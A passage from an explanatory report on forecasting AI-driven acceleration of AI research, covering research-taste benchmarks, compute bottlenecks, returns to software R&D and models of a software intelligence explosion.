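Other considerations suggest that AI's contribution is larger than 1.7. The baseline period runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. If AI made progress 5% faster on average during that period, its total effect relative to no AI would now be about 1.8 times. In addition, 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing. Staff reported twice as much benefit from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier, so the pace at the end of the year may have been well above the average.

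These estimates all describe Anthropic, and METR did not make the same assessment of its competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

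## How is the step from automated coding to automated research estimated?

A company with an automated coder (AC) still needs people to choose experiments and interpret the results. Once AI does that too, the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). For the equivalent step, *AI 2027* weighted four guesses about what the coder would still lack. The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project simulates the step instead. In the model, the step's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

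### How the model calculates progress

The model multiplies the amount of experimental work a company gets through by the value of the experiments it chooses:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Software efficiency, S, then grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, and the AI's taste rises with effective compute, which completes the feedback loop.

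Throughput, X, depends on experiment compute, C, and coding labour, L:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Both inputs are adjusted for diminishing returns before they enter the formula. Having 100 times as many coders working in parallel counts as coding 10 times as fast, and having 10 times the compute counts as having about 4.5 times as much.

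The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much faster coding can help if compute stays the same. The forecasters' 90% interval for that limit, the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, runs from 2 to 201. With ρ at its median, coding that is 30 times faster would raise throughput 1.3-fold at the bottom of that interval and 5.4-fold at the top. The first of the three inputs could therefore change the pace of software progress by a factor of four.

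### Taste as a number

The model gives the company's median researcher a taste of 1. In Lifland's December settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, so an experiment this person chooses is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher chooses. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5. A survey of 12 people provides some support for this, since their answers imply that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the profession as lower down.

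In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all positions. With the December settings, an AI whose taste matches the median researcher's raises that average by 12%, and an AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%. An AI that matches the best researcher multiplies the average by 3.4, so most of the benefit comes late in the step. Using an average probably undervalues the best researchers, who also set directions for their colleagues, and it ignores any advantage from combining human and AI judgement.

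The "taste slope" is the number of standard deviations by which the AI's taste rises for a given proportional increase in effective compute.

| Forecaster's median | Taste slope | Top-to-median taste ratio | Growth in effective compute from median to top taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | about 200-fold |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | about 120-fold |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | about 60-fold |
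| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | about 4 | about 40-fold |

The last column is reconstructed from the group's published figures for its December median case, which imply that taste improves by about 19% with each doubling of effective compute. The other rows scale that rate by the slope.

A simplified formula shows how the inputs combine:

time from AC to SAR = (3.1 − z) / (k × g)

Here z is the AC's taste in standard deviations above the median researcher, k is the number of standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in effective compute, and g is the number of tenfold increases per year. The slopes in the table correspond to values of k between about 1.35 and 1.9. If the AC starts with median taste and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the step takes 2.3 years with Lifland's December slope and 1.6 years with Kokotajlo's. If automated coding doubles the growth rate, the times fall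 to 1.1 and 0.8 years. If the AC also starts one standard deviation above the median, they fall to about nine and six months. In the full simulation, growth also speeds up during the step.

The starting point is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. In Kokotajlo's December run, AI reached the research taste of a median researcher when coding was about ten times faster than without AI. He thought that sounded about right. An AC corresponds to a larger coding speedup, 20 to 32 times, so its research taste would start somewhat above the median.

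### Evidence for the slope

Nobody has a long series of measurements of AI research taste to extrapolate, so the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had moved from the level of an ordinary human practitioner to that of the best on a variety of other measures. This evidence comes from real systems, but it concerns other skills. Skills with a long record of human and AI scores tend to be easy to score, and AI companies can train directly on such tasks. Taste is hard to score, which is why so few people have measured it, and it could improve more slowly as a result. The estimate of how quickly taste improves accounts for most of the difference between the group's median takeoff and the faster one in *AI 2027*.

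More direct evidence came in August 2026 from P-Zero Research, which was preparing an evaluation of research taste. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performed as well as expert humans on tasks whose results can be checked. Lifland raised his slope and taste ratio because of the evaluation, which also influenced Halstead's choices. Kokotajlo kept his values because his slope was already higher than theirs.

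Taken at face value, this result affects the starting point much more than the slope. Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation then put an AC about 21 months away. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, taste would improve by 2.6 to 3.4 standard deviations in that time at the forecasters' August slopes. An AI that matched the median researcher in August 2026 would be close to a SAR, or past it, by the time the AC arrived, so the second transition would take almost no time. This calculation assumes that P-Zero's experts resemble the staff of a leading AI company and that taste on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research.

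Part of *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts, suggests slower progress. In this part, models predict the scores of experiments proposed by people and AI before anyone runs them. Guessing that each score will equal the previous one gives an error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gives 0.561. Models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and the smallest possible error. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

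This shows that AI can match experts on a measure of taste while still lacking a large part of the underlying skill. But the date is not a forecast for SAR, because the best human researchers might not close 90% of the gap either, and predicting results is only one of the skills needed to choose experiments well.

### Taste where nobody can check the answer

A checkable task comes with a goal, such as a higher score on a given test. Researchers also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. Tests of this judgement have to use human opinion or later events as the standard, and AI does worse on them.

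Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, its score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance.

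The human benchmark is also weak. Anthropic reports that researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% when they judged proposals alone, and 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team had kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. Neither the people nor Fable had the resources to form a considered opinion, so the test may measure first impressions more than taste.

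*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares populations of proposals instead of asking for individual preferences. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, including machine learning systems and automated research, and the benchmark measured how well they matched the directions human researchers took in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human level, and populations up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. This matters for a SAR because a company would run many copies of it, and running more copies adds little if they overlook the same ideas.

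In the same study's blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst ratings, which counts against the explanation that the AI might choose different directions because it has better taste than humans. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and trailed them most in expected success. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, are more cautious. They measure how often models choose the same next step as a paper's authors, without assuming that the authors were right, and find that different models share some preferences that differ from the authors' choices.

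Later events are a less subjective measure of research taste, though not necessarily a better one. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

Proposing good experiments may also be easier for AI than choosing among them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose, rank and forecast small follow-up experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but considered only 73 of those non-obvious as well. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that ranking worked better than taking the experiment the model wrote first. Because the auditors were also AI, the test could miss any blind spots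 they share with the models being tested.

These tests are consistent with AI being good at improving a given score and much weaker at choosing what to work on. How long that weakness would delay a SAR depends on how much AI research relies on choosing well. Much of the work at AI companies aims at measurable targets, so taste that can be checked against such a target may cover more of it than it would in most sciences.

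Some forecasters do not treat research taste as a separate skill. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines it with software engineering and forecasts the automation of both together. Coding and taste might be similar skills applied to tasks of different sizes, with coding used for small tasks and taste for large ones. If so, an automated coder able to manage the largest projects would already have much of the taste it needs.

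### Amdahl's law

Even excellent judgement has to wait for experiments to finish. Amdahl's law, the basis of one objection to *AI 2027*, puts a number on this limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how much faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people spend six coding and analysing results and four waiting for experiments. If AI makes the six weeks of work 30 times faster, the project takes 4.2 weeks, and the speed-up is 2.4. Infinitely fast AI would bring it only to 2.5, because the four weeks of waiting remain.

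Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a company can learn more from each experiment, and a numerical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, and an AI with better taste raises this to one in four. The company then makes two and a half times as many improvements from the same number of experiments. Combined with the faster work, this speeds up its research about sixfold, although no experiment finishes any sooner. This is why the AI Futures Project's model multiplies throughput by taste instead of including taste as an input to the throughput formula.

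The reply depends on taste improving without many more experiments, and it may not. People learn which ideas tend to work by seeing results, and that knowledge goes out of date as methods change. If AI acquires taste in the same way, a shortage of compute for experiments will slow improvement in taste as well as the experiments themselves. The model leaves out this effect because it treats taste as depending only on effective compute.

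Amdahl's law also applies to research tasks that only humans can do. If such tasks make up a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many AI researchers the company runs. But this limit rises as AI learns to do more of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), technical progress makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Cheaper labour helps less and less if that share stays the same, but cutting the share from a tenth to a twentieth doubles the maximum speedup. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough, though it calls the evidence for this indirect.

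### Can labour replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed. In practice, extra labour can reduce the need for compute, for example by finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The standard production function with a constant elasticity is

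F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is compute's weight. The throughput formula earlier in this section has the same form, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and its median of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87.

If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 2, labour can replace compute, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30 times its original level. If σ is 0.5, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or just under 2 times its original level, and more labour adds almost nothing.

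| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.87 | 6.7 | 22 | about 88 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

An elasticity just below 1 behaves much like an elasticity of exactly 1 until labour has grown enormously. Labour probably grows too little between AC and SAR for the difference between 0.87 and 1 to matter much. An elasticity of 0.5 would slow the step considerably, and only better taste could then make up for the shortage of compute.

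Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that a lack of compute would not hold back a large AI workforce.

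They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. In that case, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments the company can afford. Models grew faster than computing prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

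| Data or method | Elasticity, any research compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict company pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. The estimates in the right-hand column are always near or below zero, but the left-hand column is less stable. Changing how they calculated compute prices brings the estimate there below 1, where the two inputs count as complements rather than substitutes.

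The data are also too coarse to choose between the two columns. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one news report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption fixes the ratio of experiments to model size in advance. The near-frontier regression also controls for training compute, which leaves only the number of employees to explain. The estimate near zero may therefore reflect hiring more than whether researchers can manage with fewer large experiments. The high estimate has a related weakness, since compute per employee may have risen only because companies were scaling up their models.

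Even with perfect data, the estimates would be difficult to apply to automated research. Compute per employee rose over the period, whereas automated research would greatly reduce compute per unit of labour. The estimates would therefore have to be extrapolated in the opposite direction, far outside the range the companies experienced.

### Other demands on the same chips

Work in 2026 has not settled the elasticity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets experiment compute aside to focus on how AI labour replaces human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds further constraints to its model. A company needs data, and it needs computing power to run its AI researchers and train the next model as well as to run experiments. If it runs more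 AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, it has less computing power left for their experiments, so increasing one half of the throughput formula reduces the other.

The AI Futures Project defines AC and SAR with small compute budgets, which limits this competition by leaving most of the chips for experiments and training. The AC's budget is larger because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

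Adding experiment compute to the model moved Lifland's date for a superhuman coder about a year later. He also thinks the model leaves out one way a company with abundant AI labour could get around the compute constraint, which is to move to research that needs more thought and fewer large experiments. Today's companies may neglect such research because skilled people are scarce. Kokotajlo wants to look more closely at delays that more compute would not remove, such as steps that must happen one after another.

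## How fast could automated research lead to superintelligence?

Once a company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), each software improvement makes its AI researchers more capable but leaves harder discoveries for them to make. The balance between these two effects determines whether the last transitions, from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI), take months or decades. If research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of further discoveries while computing power stays the same, progress keeps accelerating. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

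### The runaway condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show how progress could either slow or accelerate. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, two AIs take three months to write the six, four AIs take four and a half months to write the 18, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead needs only three papers and the third four and a half, those doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an infinite series of doublings, including the first, would take eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as many papers as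 the last.

Forecasters describe this balance with the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings in software quality gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double software quality once, the total effort so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The effort needed for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) times the effort needed for the one before. Meanwhile the AI researchers get through twice as much work, because their own software is twice as good. The length of each doubling relative to the last is therefore

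2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold improvement) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months | Runs away |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | Runs away |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | Runs away |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | Steady growth |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | Fades |

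The formula gives infinite quality after 3.4 months if r is 2, and after just over nine months if r is 1.2. Real software has limits, so r must fall towards zero at some point and end the acceleration.

The formula also assumes that twice the labour does twice the research. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so the gain is smaller. This makes both outcomes milder but does not move the threshold. If twice the workforce makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and r is 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, rather than 0.71 times.

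Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months before automation, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two, since the chips that train a frontier model could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to the recent yearly progress of AI from software and hardware together. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

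### What the estimates of r are based on

For *AI 2027*, r follows from the guesses behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19-year figure, not from a measurement. In those guesses, cumulative research grows from ten years to 15 between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and a SAR, which is 0.58 doublings of effort. Their survey suggested that research would become about five times faster over the same stretch, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the stretch took ten years of research instead of five, r would be about 2.3, so the value of 4 depends on the five-year guess and provides no separate support for it.

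The code behind the published dates used less extreme values. The AI Futures Project later reported that these were 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling took 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the last.

Davidson, who relies mainly on measured efficiency trends, gave a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. In the table, that revision nearly doubles the time for a 1,000-fold improvement.

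The trends come from fields where researchers can measure both the effort and the gains. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated r in several of these fields, and Forethought collected the central values.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
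| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

The chess estimate is based on the best data, because Stockfish's developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves play. Its standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 would not be surprising. In the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement to compare with the number of people publishing papers, and none of the estimates is significantly above 1. The interval for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

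Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. In the simple model, better software lets the company run more AI researchers on its chips. The computer vision data measure how much compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Neither measures how much compute the finished system needs to run.

Forethought argues that the figures leave out much of the progress. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, so counting them might double r, and counting entirely new abilities might double it again. This raises Forethought's range for r to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The threshold lies well inside this final range, and the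 adjustments behind the range are judgements.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting papers gives a central estimate above 1. The other measure combines OpenAI's staff with its spending on compute. Between 2022 and 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending 3.7-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software improved threefold. Dividing the logarithm of software improvement by the logarithm of input growth gives an r of about 0.96.

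If compute stops growing, only labour, which has a one-third weight in the research input, can still increase. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model, this divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. The two-thirds weight on compute is a guess based on how companies divide their research budgets.

Both measures of effort are incomplete. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which probably grows more slowly than its own research, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that economists designed the underlying model for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested the model under such conditions.

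Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They give no figure for r, but Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their position as an r near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. Erdil and Barnett consider a runaway about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input, but they doubt that it is the only one. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, and they suspect that the growth in compute helped cause the progress.

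They add that if AI labour could replace experiments only as well as labour replaces capital in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with somewhat easier substitution, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold.

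### Efficiency gains and capability gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland trace most of their disagreement with Davidson to how each measures progress. Davidson measures how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to measure how much computing power the older algorithm would need to match what the newer one achieves on a fixed budget. They call the first approach measuring "down" and the second measuring "up".

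The two methods agree if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they diverge if the older algorithm scales badly. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player of recent years, would never match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Similarly, if no amount of compute would bring a 2015 algorithm up to present performance, measuring the gain by the extra compute it would need gives an infinite result. Davidson doubles r to allow for new capabilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too little.

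Experiments have since shown that the two methods can give different results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which researchers trained an older kind of language network, the LSTM, and a modern version of its successor, the Transformer, at various sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of over 20,000, mostly from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

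This supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that measuring up gives larger numbers. It also weakens the case for runaway progress on fixed hardware. If an innovation is worth more at larger scales, some of the past decade's software progress came from applying old ideas in ever larger training runs, and that source of progress ends when the runs stop growing. A related obstacle is that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm, according to work at the University of Chicago that Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

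The evidence for such scale dependence is thin, however. The experiments behind the 20,000-fold figure stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure extrapolates the trend across five more orders of magnitude. The study also left out gains from better data and from training after the initial phase, both of which are now a large part of the work at AI companies.

### How fast is software improving?

For the same research effort, faster software progress means a higher r. Many of the estimates above assumed that software improved about threefold a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to a third. More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's later review gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The error bars on the individual estimates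 it collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

If Ho and Whitfill's other inputs stay the same, sixfold annual software progress raises their r from 0.96 to about 1.6, and tenfold progress raises it to 2. With compute held fixed, r is only 0.5 and 0.7 at those rates. To reach an r of 1 on fixed hardware, software would have to improve about 32-fold a year, which is inside Epoch AI's interval but far above its best guess. Whether compute is held fixed therefore affects the result more than the recent upward revisions do.

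At a tenfold yearly gain, software would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model whose design is not radically different. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a gain and suspects that better training data explain most of it. One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such gains may be poor evidence about an intelligence explosion, since copying a stronger teacher reduces the compute needed for an existing ability without extending what AI can do. Ho and Whitfill say they could become less confident in an explosion if data turned out to be the main source of software progress.

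Better data may also explain why capabilities kept improving over a year in which, as Epoch AI observes, training compute grew little. This continued improvement is evidence against the strongest form of scale dependence, in which software stops improving unless training runs keep growing. Software progress may still depend on having plenty of compute for experiments.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

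How far an explosion would go depends on more than whether r is above 1. Davidson's 2023 report gave a 65% chance of a runaway once AI had automated its own research, with a median gain of two to three orders of magnitude in effective compute if it happened. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated size and speed together. Their simulation draws three main quantities at random: how much research speeds up at the moment of full automation, the value of r after that, and how far software is from its limits.

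They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which includes the contribution from growing compute, so software improvements alone would have to match what software and hardware now achieve together. Three years of progress at that pace is equivalent to roughly three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

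Both probabilities concern what happens after full automation, not when it will arrive. The forecast falls between the extremes in this debate. In a typical outcome, AI advances several times faster than usual for a year, while an explosion that fits a decade of progress into one year happens in a minority of cases. The result depends heavily on judgement because nobody has observed any of the three inputs.

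### Runaway progress from research taste alone

The AI Futures Project prefers to model the quality of AI researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden convert every gain into an equivalent number of parallel workers. Because a shortage of experiment compute limits what extra coding can add, the Project asks whether better research taste could sustain runaway progress without further help from coding or new chips. It calls this a taste-only singularity.

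With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, it could not. Each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last:

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.21

The first number sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and the second how quickly taste improves. Each doubling of software quality makes the next improvement about 24% harder (2^0.315) and taste about 19% better (2^0.248), so difficulty grows slightly faster. This is equivalent to an r of 0.79 in the earlier formula. The slowdown is gradual because research speed doubles only once for every four doublings of software quality, each of which takes about 5% longer than the one before.

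The median is also close to the threshold. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than *AI 2027*'s median case. The modelers assumed that AI which learns coding quickly will tend to learn taste quickly too, so an early superhuman coder is often followed by a fast takeoff.

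By August 2026 the group's forecasters expected taste to improve faster. If their new medians for taste go into the same formula, and difficulty stays at its December value, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last for Lifland, 0.92 times for Halstead and 0.89 times for Kokotajlo. Halstead and Kokotajlo would then expect a runaway, because each doubling would take less time than the one before.

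The time needed also depends on how far AI has to improve. In Lifland's December settings, going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes a 200-fold increase in effective compute. A SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so getting from the best researcher to a SIAR takes a further 200 × 200, or 40,000-fold, increase. With Kokotajlo's August slope, that last step takes about a 1,600-fold increase. The three years of progress in Davidson and Houlden's forecast would roughly cover the 1,600-fold increase but fall short of the 40,000-fold one.

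If the first doubling of software quality after SAR takes a month and computing power stays fixed, a SIAR would arrive about 22 months after the SAR under Lifland's December figures and about nine months after under Kokotajlo's. If neither path sped up or slowed down, the times would be about 15 and 11 months. The gap would then be about four months instead of 13, so most of it depends on whether research speeds up or slows down. Both calculations assume that taste keeps improving at the same rate far above the human range, where there are no data. *AI 2027*'s figures of 19 and 95 human-only years for the last two steps depend on similar extrapolation.

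### How far software can improve

Epoch AI's *GATE* model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its present level by default, while Davidson's 2023 model sets the cap at a trillion. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. On Lifland's December settings, a company with fixed computing power needs a 40,000-fold improvement to get from SAR to SIAR, so a cap of 10,000 would stop it before it reached SIAR.

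The ceiling affects the size of an explosion much more than its date. If r stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, software becomes 10,000 times as good after about seven months and a trillion times as good after about nine. But r would probably decline on the way to the ceiling, so the last gains would take longer than this.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect that AI can improve far beyond the first fully automated researchers. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to think they are the most intelligent beings possible. Training the first such AI will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so a more efficient way to learn must exist. These arguments make a ceiling just above human level unlikely, but they don't help much in choosing between 10,000 and a trillion.

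Davidson and Houlden based their ceiling on interviews about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, and they call the result especially speculative. In a reply to a reader, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in their simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

### Retraining and new chips

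The formula for r assumes that each discovery improves the AI researchers at once. In practice, many discoveries help only after the company has trained a new model, which can take months. Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion without preventing it, because the company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose that training takes two months and the company then finds a 30-fold improvement. It can finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model better. If each run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take only three months.

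The hard part is finding a 30-fold improvement each time. With r at 1.2, the first one takes about four months even if companies use every discovery immediately, so a two-month wait for training is a substantial delay at first and a smaller one later. Companies could also favour improvements that need little retraining, such as better tools around an existing model.

If r is below 1 and computing power is fixed, progress keeps slowing. New chips counteract this slowdown. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the company can run more AI researchers each year, and in the simple model software quality eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. With r at 0.8, it grows four times as fast, so if computing power doubles every year, software quality doubles four times a year, a 16-fold improvement. With r at 0.5, software quality grows only as fast as computing power.

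Because the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes growth in computing power, its takeoffs are less polarised than those in *AI 2027*. It gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the earlier model's median, but also less weight to extremely slow ones. Under Lifland's settings, ASI follows the automated coder within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%.

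Kokotajlo's all-things-considered probabilities are 30% and 60%. He adjusted the three-year figure more, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and manufacturing chips and in automating the wider economy, which take longer to have an effect than better software does. He also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He partly suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast because a lot of computing power would have accumulated by then, though the model tends to predict the opposite.

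## How do estimates for single stages combine?

Forecasters combine estimates for single steps by multiplying the probabilities and adding the durations. Both calculations are easy to get wrong when the steps depend on one another, as the steps from automated coding to superintelligence do.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose a chain has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening. Multiplying gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. That is the chance of completing the chain only if each 70% already assumes that every earlier step has happened. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

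P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the steps tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, estimating each one separately, based on the world as it looks today, makes the product of the estimates too low.

For example, a forecaster might think AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance, so each step taken alone has a 70% chance. The chance that all five succeed is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.45⁵, which is 40%, whereas 0.7⁵ is 17%. Each success is evidence that automation is easy, so it raises the chance of the next step. Given that all earlier steps succeeded, the second to fifth steps have chances of 79%, 86%, 90% and 93%, and multiplying 70% by these four figures gives the correct 40%.

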